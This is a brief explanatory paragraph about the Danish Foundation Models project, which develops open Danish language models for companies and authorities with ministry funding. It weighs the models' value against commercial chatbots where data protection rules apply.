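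Under the University of Copenhagen's *Danish Foundation Models* project, three universities and the Alexandra Institute are developing open Danish language models for companies and authorities between 2024 and 2027. According to Aarhus University, the digitalisation ministry gave the partners 30.7 million kroner to build a secure platform. The reasoning resembles Kofod-Petersen's 2020 argument for shared Danish language tools. ChatGPT and similar products already handle Danish, so the value of the new models may depend on whether authorities can use them for work where data protection requirements rule out a commercial chatbot.
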